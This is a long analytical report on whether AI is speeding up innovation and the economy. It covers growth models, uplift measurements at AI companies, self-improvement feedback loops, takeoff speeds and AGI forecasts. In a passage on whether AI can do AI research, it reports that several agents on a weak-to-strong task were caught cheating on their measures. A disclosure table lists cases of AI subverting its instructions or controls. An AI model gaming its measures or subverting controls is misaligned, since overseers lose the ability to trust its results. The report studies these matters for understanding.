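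A tenfold increase in the pace of automation sounds extreme by historical standards, but perhaps less so for a technology that companies can copy at almost no cost. People had to design each past machine for a particular job, and an AI system that learned new jobs by itself would remove that step. *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, published by Bayesian Investor (2026), makes roughly this objection to Jones and Tonetti. Its author expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because automation will happen sooner than even their fastest simulation allows.

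Other models produce explosive growth with much less automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations in which growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These rates are not directly comparable with Jones and Tonetti's finding that infinite productivity in a third of the economy adds 18 percent to output, because that figure is a one-time gain with everything else held constant, while Epoch AI's are yearly rates in a growing economy. Still, the results differ enough to be a reason to distrust any forecast that rests on a single model.

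AI could also find ways round a slow step without speeding it up. Music companies once had to press discs and deliver them to shops, until software made the deliveries unnecessary for most listeners. In medicine, researchers might replace a five-year survival trial with a blood test that predicts survival after three months. They would first have to show that the test predicts survival by comparing it with the results of long trials. Those results may already exist for diseases that researchers have studied for decades, but they may not exist for a new kind of treatment, in which case the first few drugs would still need long trials.

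Scarcity gives companies a strong incentive to look for such alternatives. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, wages outside knowledge work are 34 percent higher in 2030 than they would have been without AI, because cheap designs and plans increase the demand for people who can build things. A robot that is too expensive to replace an electrician today might be worth buying at that wage.

Robots are the most direct way to overcome limits on physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid progress in robotics out of their model and stop at 2030 largely for that reason. If robots could build factories, power plants and more robots, the amount of physical work an economy could do would no longer depend on the number of people. Damon Binder has argued that AGI would set off an "industrial explosion" of this kind. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's analysis shows that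 such an explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. Some delays would remain even with robots, because running a thousand times as many experiments on cells would not make the cells divide any faster.

### Which facts would settle the dispute

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to economists' belief that weak links are a serious constraint. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the two groups remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because they start from different beliefs about the world rather than about AI. Some of those beliefs concern measurable quantities.

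The elasticity of substitution between tasks has the largest effect on the calculations. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that some published estimates are above 1, where the ceilings disappear, and others are below it. The right value may also depend on how much time people have to adjust. A hospital can't replace its nurses with better software this month, but over 20 years it might reorganise care to need fewer of them. A low estimate from short-run data would then exaggerate the bottleneck over the decades that matter for growth.

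The speed at which the human share of tasks falls is easier to track, at least in principle. If that share kept halving every 40 years while AI improved dramatically, Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation would look about right. If it halved within five or ten years, that would support their critics. It would also matter which tasks were automated, because automating the quick parts of a job may not make the whole job much faster. In research, for the same reason, the time from an idea to a tested result is a more useful measure than the number of ideas.

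Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). GDP may be a poor guide that early, since almost all the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027. Adoption should differ sooner, because the extreme scenario requires companies to hand over office work quickly. Evidence about medicine will take longer. If AI-designed drugs succeed in trials much more often than other drugs, better design can partly make up for slow testing. If they fail just as often, medicine will need more or faster trials, however many candidates AI supplies.

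## What measurements show about acceleration so far

If AI is speeding up innovation, the evidence should appear first inside AI companies, whose staff use the newest models before anyone else and do most of their work on computers. These companies can measure research inputs, such as the hours that AI agents run, much more easily than outputs. The reported increases are also smaller for measures closer to the final result. One input at OpenAI rose a hundredfold in six months, while the best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

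### Agent hours and compute

Before June 2026, AI agents at OpenAI ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, with a workday defined as eight hours. That is equivalent to about one agent running 24 hours a day for each researcher. Use varied widely among researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while those in the top tenth each used more than $7,000.

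Running time is a poor measure of research progress, because an agent that spends all night on a bad idea adds as many hours to the total as one that spends the night finding a better training method.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a model released in July, reports that the share of research compute spent on running models to help staff with code grew 100-fold over six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, but the announcement doesn't give the starting figure, so this use might now take up half of OpenAI's research compute or a thousandth of it. OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress.

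The number of experiments is a somewhat more direct measure of progress. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had far more compute than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Fewer researchers now come to the office hours where other teams help with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Agents seem to have removed a small but real delay there.

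### Lines of code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. The amount had stayed flat for Anthropic's first four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the merged code.

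Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. One reason is that code now takes less effort to produce, so engineers take on jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would have been unlikely to spend four years of an engineer's time on those fixes, so they were probably worth much less to it than that.

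Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, considers a case in which engineers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportion. Even if coding became instant, they could finish only twice as many projects and merge only twice as much code. More projects of the same kind therefore can't easily explain an eightfold rise in merged code. Engineers must be writing more code for each project, getting AI's help with the other work, or both.

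Faster coding has also shifted delays to other steps, as Amdahl's law would predict. Human review of new code became a bottleneck at Anthropic, which now has Claude check every change first. Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

### Why people overestimate their own gains

"Uplift" means how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it, and the easiest way to estimate it is to ask people. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The poll was larger than the company's earlier ones, some of which had fewer than 20 respondents.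 METR (2026) had criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

Estimates from outside Anthropic are lower. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth with it (value). The median answer was threefold for speed and, depending on how the question was worded, between 1.4-fold and twofold for value.

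The gap arises because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week. That is a large gain in speed but a small gain in value if the display hardly matters to the project. Value is the better measure for research as a whole.

Even the answers about value may be too high. People have to imagine how their month would have gone without AI, and few have a recent month without it for comparison. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been in the past. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated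 their gains.

The same workers estimated the increase in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5-fold in March 2027. The upward trend is more credible than the estimates themselves, because a constant bias would affect every year equally.

### Trials with and without AI

The best evidence that self-reports overstate AI's benefit comes from a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), yet the developers believed it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

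The slowdown was measured with the AI tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits needed 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included zero effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially since METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks for which AI was most useful.

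This problem gets worse as AI improves, so METR has since compared a newer model with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training a model. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone had AI, so nobody had a reason to hold back tasks. But the pilot covers only one task, with a clear score, and much research has no fixed goal or quick way to check the result.

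### What agents achieve alone

Tests without human participants avoid the problem of imagined comparisons. Anthropic measures how much each new Claude model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against treating these numbers as real savings in training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was.

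The results are very different when people have already removed most of the inefficiency. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It then gave several models more than $10,000 to spend on agents and experiments, starting from the contest's record in March 2026. At small budgets the best agents achieved more than people would have for the same money, but they achieved less once spending passed a point no higher than $3,000.

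METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find those quickly, and after that, spending more money yields little further improvement, whereas people continue to make progress. Experts have worked on a leading company's training code for years, so it probably resembles the contest more than Anthropic's test. But METR's experiment didn't include people working with agents, and such teams might do better than either alone.

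METR's results went out of date quickly. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvements beyond random variation, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real ones. By the time METR published these results in July 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 9.7 percent on OpenAI's own NanoGPT-based test, up from 2.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

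### Anthropic's overall pace

The most direct way to measure acceleration is to check whether new models are improving faster than before. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, training compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

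If both central estimates are right, progress is now twice as fast as it used to be and would be only 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI speeds it up by about 67 percent. Anthropic's researchers reported a much larger, fourfold uplift, but the two figures are less inconsistent than they look, because making people four times as productive raises the total by only 59 percent if they supply a third of research effort and compute supplies the rest.

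The doubling warrants caution. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times the earlier pace. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI may be improving faster than on messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Still, the assessment is stronger evidence of acceleration than any count of code or agent hours, because it concerns the models themselves.

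### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Progress can speed up because a company keeps adding chips and staff. Self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if it stopped adding them. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt to find out whether AI had reached that point, using the condition

r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

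Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Judging by how scores rise with training compute, a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so the last term is 6.5. The value of r is set to 1 because efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year.

With r at 1, the loop just sustains itself if each point of capability adds 15 percent to research effort. A gain of 0.065 points then adds about 1 percent to effort, which raises efficiency by another 1 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

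No one has measured that gain directly. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimated it from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. When Sonnet was released, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI later made researchers four times as productive, each point raised their productivity by about 9 percent, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. By this estimate, the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

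The inputs are weak enough to change the answer. The table varies one at a time.

| Assumption | Gain per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 9% | 15% |
| Uplift is twofold, the top of METR's survey range | 4% | 15% |
| Uplift is 1.4-fold, the bottom of that range | 2% | 15% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 7% |

With METR's survey figures, the loop falls short by a factor of about 3.5 to 7, much closer to Naam's estimate of five to ten. The last row uses the highest of three published estimates of efficiency growth, which would raise r to about 2.1 and put the loop above the threshold, but only if research effort grew no faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. The estimates of r from longer histories are just as uncertain.

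The original calculation also overstates the gain by assuming that an uplift to researchers raises research as a whole by the same proportion. If people supply only a third of research effort, the gain per point falls from 9 to about 3 percent.

However, 9 percent is an average, and the most recent points may have added much more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points had raised productivity only 1.3-fold and the other eight had raised it the rest of the way to fourfold, each of the later points would have added about 15 percent, roughly the threshold.

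METR's pilot fits the calculation better because it compares two models directly. A 1.8-fold speed-up would meet the threshold if Fable 5 scored at most about four points above Opus 4.6. But the pilot measured people's time on a task that suits AI well, so the gain for research as a whole was probably smaller.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain from spending. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the gain per point equals the share spent on running AI multiplied by a number that compares the value of a smarter model with that of more copies. Existing estimates of that number, based on old data, range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a company would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would barely be enough. In this model, the strength of the loop rises in proportion to the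 share spent on running AI, so OpenAI's hundredfold figure could mean that the loop became much stronger in six months but is still far too weak to reach the threshold.

### What laboratories could publish

Companies could remove much of the uncertainty by releasing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues list the data their calculation lacks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, partly to find out whether people can still oversee the research. The table gives the main requests.

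| Data | Who asks for it | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Cunningham and colleagues | How fast efficiency is growing |
| Spending on experiments and on running AI for research | Both | How strong the loop is and whether experiments limit it |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers | Both | How fast the human part of research effort is growing |
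| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Cunningham and colleagues | AI's direct contribution |
| How researchers spend their time | Chan and colleagues | Which tasks still need people |
| AI's permissions and its use in high-stakes decisions | Chan and colleagues | How much control people have given up |
| Cases of AI subverting its instructions or controls | Chan and colleagues | Whether oversight is keeping up |

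Some of this is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. They also want separate figures for safety research, which might speed up less than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap alternative to Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiments with random compute budgets. Companies could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, compute is the bottleneck.

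OpenAI has started to publish more. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, released in November 2026, covers agent use relative to labour costs, how researchers spend their time, and the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Mathematics and the wider economy

Outside AI research, the clearest sign of acceleration is in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which people had worked on for years.

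Solving a famous problem is better evidence of progress than writing more lines of code, which may be worthless. But a list of solved problems leaves out how much compute the solutions took, so readers can't tell whether research became more productive or companies just spent more on it. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, since people had already chosen the questions and a computer can check many of the answers. Rapid progress there is therefore weak evidence that AI research or medicine will speed up as much.

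National statistics show nothing comparable. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small compared with its measured abilities. They cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

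The amount of code has also grown sharply outside the AI companies. GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate, according to Anthropic. If code volume were a good measure of productivity, the software industry, at least, should have been transformed by now. The gap between code growth and GDP growth is too large to be explained by the benefits of AI that GDP misses, even though people value chatbots at far more than they pay for them.

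In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which first appeared in 2015, William Nordhaus searched national statistics for signs of explosive growth. He reasoned that if ever cheaper computing could replace other inputs, productivity and wages would grow faster and faster, a rising share of income would go to the owners of capital, and computers and software would make up a rising share of that capital. Most of his tests came out negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that they would have needed about a century to reach the levels he associated with a singularity.

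The capital test would probably look more positive today, since Korinek says investment in AI has grown 2.5-fold in each of the past two years. The productivity test would probably still be negative, since Korinek also said that AI's effects were not yet visible in national statistics. Companies build data centres before they earn anything from them, so the capital test could turn positive years before the productivity test. It could also give a false positive if investors are paying for gains that never arrive.

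## Whether there is a single point of takeover, and when it might come

Asking when AI will take over innovation seems to call for a single date, but at least three events could count as the takeover:

- AI becomes able to do every research task as well as people at no greater cost, which is AGI in the growth sense.
- AI progress becomes self-sustaining, so that it would keep speeding up even if nobody added chips or staff.
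- Economic growth rises far above its usual 2 percent a year.

These events could happen in different orders, and some of them might never happen.

### How the three events can come apart

Progress could become self-sustaining while people still do most of the research. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, AI needs to automate only 13 percent of production and research, as long as the remaining human work doesn't become a bottleneck. Growth accelerates very slowly just above that threshold, so people might not notice for years that they had crossed it.

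AI could also take over all AI research without progress becoming self-sustaining. If r is below 1, research would speed up when AI took over, perhaps by a lot, and then gradually slow down.

Fast progress in AI could leave GDP almost unchanged, either because the progress is limited to the narrow abilities that improve algorithms or because AI is still a small part of the economy. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates the second possibility by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1 percent of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 2 percent.

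| Year | AI's share of output at the end of the year | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 3 | 49% | 81% |
| 4 | 90% | 438% |

The AI part of the economy grows at the same rate throughout, yet overall growth goes from nearly normal to explosive in two years, so people watching GDP would have little warning.

Growth could also speed up before AGI arrives. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research, in which case output might rise quickly while people still directed the search for new ideas.

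### Gradual and sudden transitions

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes a way to tell a gradual transition from a sudden one. He predicts a "slow takeoff", in which the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than anything in the economic record. AI Impacts, a research group, compares this definition with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could be moderate or even fast on Bostrom's scale.

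Christiano argues that before anyone builds AGI powerful enough to double the economy in a year, somebody will probably have built AI that is slightly worse. If that weaker AI can raise growth to 50 percent, companies will use it, and the world will have changed radically by the time the stronger AI arrives. People who expect a sudden transition think the weaker AI might not be very useful.

Tom Davidson modeled the gradual view in 2023. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains why the later stages would go much faster than the early ones. The first useful AI systems speed up AI research a little, better ones speed it up more, and nearly human-level ones do most of the research. The transition is gradual because there is no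 jump between one system and the next, but three years would give governments and companies little time to adapt.

A sudden transition might come from a single insight that turns systems far below human level into systems at or above it. It could also follow from Amdahl's law. If AI works 1,000 times as fast as people but people still do 1 percent of the work, a project goes 91 times as fast as it would without AI. Once AI takes over that last 1 percent, the project goes 1,000 times as fast. Steady growth in the number of tasks AI can do could therefore cause a large jump in research speed when AI takes over the last few.

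AI's abilities have so far improved without a single decisive insight, which favours the gradual view, but change inside AI companies has still been quick. According to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

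The economic part of Christiano's prediction looks weaker. AI can now prove famous theorems, but growth is far below 19 percent a year. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. If it arrived that soon, the economy would still be growing at roughly its normal rate at the time.

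Even if superintelligence appeared before the economy changed much, world output might still double over four years before it doubled over one, because factories and power plants take time to build. The takeoff would then count as slow by the 2018 definition. The definition also depends on how fast AI spreads. The economy in the example above doesn't meet it, but would narrowly do so if the AI part tripled each year instead of growing tenfold, even though AI makes no sudden jump in either case. GDP is therefore a poor way to judge whether AI took over research gradually.

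### The objection that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there is any threshold worth watching for. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, they contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which exploded unmistakably and changed world politics almost at once. They expect people to disagree about whether a company has built AGI, and they expect it to have no immediate effect on the economy.

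Their main reason is that technology spreads slowly. Companies have to develop products, train their workers and reorganise around the new technology, and governments have to change laws. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to have their full effects. Even during the industrial revolution, growth averaged less than 3 percent a year, and the period was extraordinary because growth continued for so long. Kapoor and Narayanan add that steam power alone was not enough to cause an industrial revolution, since the Romans knew of it and did not have one.

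They also argue that laboratory tests can't establish whether AI outperforms people at their jobs. For example, an AI can't do everything a medical researcher does unless society lets it run large experiments on patients. The growth sense of AGI avoids part of this problem because it separates what AI can do from what people allow it to do. But the only convincing way to show that AI can do every research task is still to let it try, so people may recognise AGI in the growth sense only some time after it arrives.

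In September 2026, Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, but their announcements gave other businesses no particular reason to change their plans. This fits the essay's prediction well.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept, however, that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and that it might cause some sudden effects even if AI spread slowly. They recommend early warning systems for it, but say definitions of AGI don't capture it, because a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself. This is a good objection to definitions based on range of ability, but it is weaker against the growth sense, which is defined in terms of research. Even AGI in that sense would not guarantee that progress accelerates.

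By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were giving self-improvement more attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organisations will set how fast society changes. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

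Kapoor and colleagues treat slow adoption as something that could change. If clinical trials limit what AI can do for medicine, they want to know whether simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators could work differently.

The best reply to the "not a milestone" argument is that crossing the research threshold can bring innovations forward even if adoption stays slow. Suppose hospitals always take ten years to adopt a new treatment, and automated research finds one in 2030 that people would have found in 2045. Patients then get it in 2040 instead of 2055.

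The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related argument in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He agrees that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and points out that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. Yet GPT-6 does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did. If automated research compressed the progress between those two models into a year, he argues, the resulting AI would be much more general, even if the AI doing the research was narrow and had barely affected the economy.

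This reply holds only if AI can learn to do AI research well. Patel thinks it can, because researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, argues that the hard part is defining a measure that AI can't improve by cheating. People had to catch several of the nine agents that worked on weak-to-strong teaching cheating, which supports Wu's point, though some of the agents' other methods worked on new data. Good measures combined with human checks might allow rapid progress but not research without people.

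### What the forecasts are about

Forecasts from 2026 range from the following year to the second half of the century, but they concern different events. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) forecasts AI research with no human involvement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures group forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

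In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures were asked about an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, expects AI with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Digg reported Legg's forecast in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

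Two forecasts come from panels. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a larger panel polled in spring 2026.

| Who | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
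| Patel | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Clark | AI that could plausibly build its own successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR's pilot | AI progress at three times its earlier pace for two years, before 2029 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
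| Erdil | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Legg | Minimal AGI before 2028 | Provisionally 65% |
| Hassabis | AI with a broad range of human-level cognitive abilities | Within two to three years, as of 2026 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
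| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 (medians, if it happens this century) |

Most of these are about what AI will be able to do, and none is a forecast of GDP. Only METR's pilot and the two estimates of an intelligence explosion are directly about acceleration.

Jack Clark's forecast could come true without any lasting acceleration. Clark thinks AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but isn't sure how much of the research it can do. He argues that uncreative AI could still improve itself through routine engineering, though more slowly than AI with original ideas. That would be enough to build a successor, but perhaps not to push r above 1.

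OpenAI's date is a goal, and it may reflect the company's ambitions as much as its expectations. The system would also work under human supervision, so the target doesn't establish whether the research could go as well without people.

The AI Futures forecast depends heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, thought a Superhuman AI Researcher had an even chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later, all three expected it in 2027.

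Changing a forecast after such a surprise is reasonable, but METR's estimate is uncertain. If Anthropic's pace is only 1.3 times the earlier one, the bottom of METR's range, and AI still accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then AI is speeding up progress by about 23 percent, not 70. The group also tried several simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in research taste and in how much AI helps researchers. Most of these gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast doesn't depend on one model. But several of the methods use data from Anthropic or from AI companies' own staff.

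### Why the dates differ so much

Differing definitions explain a large part of the spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to beat top professionals on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law, sales and teaching. A system could do all of AI research and still fall far short of this. In one respect the definition is easier to meet than the growth definition of AGI, because it allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the people it replaces.

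The panel's medians also make AGI seem closer than the experts' full answers imply, because they assume that AGI will arrive before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 percent likely. Combining that figure with the panel's other answers gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The chance therefore passes 50 percent somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

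Small changes in a question's wording can move a forecast by decades. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a survey of thousands of AI researchers, whose median date for AI that could do every task better or more cheaply than people was 2047. Other participants in the same survey were asked about every occupation instead, and their median was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two medians are inconsistent, which is a reason to treat any single date from a survey with caution.

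But people also disagree about how likely the same event is. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50. Erdil attributes the difference mainly to how likely each thinks a software intelligence explosion is. He puts the chance of a large one within three years at 10 to 20 percent because he finds the evidence too weak to support a higher figure. The dispute is therefore about r and the bottlenecks that affect it.

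Beliefs about the feedback loop also determine how much the definitions matter. Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030, because he thinks automated research will quickly fix AI's other weaknesses. For him, the choice of definition changes the date by a couple of years. Someone who expects the loop to fade would expect AI to learn each occupation at roughly the ordinary pace, which could take decades longer.

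METR's pilot separates these sources of disagreement better than any comparison of dates. METR asked participants how likely it was that, before 2029, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018, counting both better methods and more training compute. When participants were told to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 percent, while the experts' stayed at about 20. So most of the disagreement about acceleration came from different expectations of what AI would be able to do.

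The groups nearly agreed about AI research but had very different expectations of what would follow for the economy. The experts' median probability for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, was above 18 percent, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. Some of it may come from interpretation, since the experts generally took the acceleration to imply AGI and the superforecasters were split. The figures are only suggestive because there were so few participants.

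The record of past forecasts gives some reason to favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. OpenAI's target was 18 months away when the company announced its research intern in September 2026, so the same ratio gives a date between March 2028 and March 2031.

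*AI 2027* also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and raised the figure to about 75 percent in July 2026. By November, however, the group estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. A good record of forecasting test scores doesn't guarantee accuracy about when research will run without people, because nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of that.
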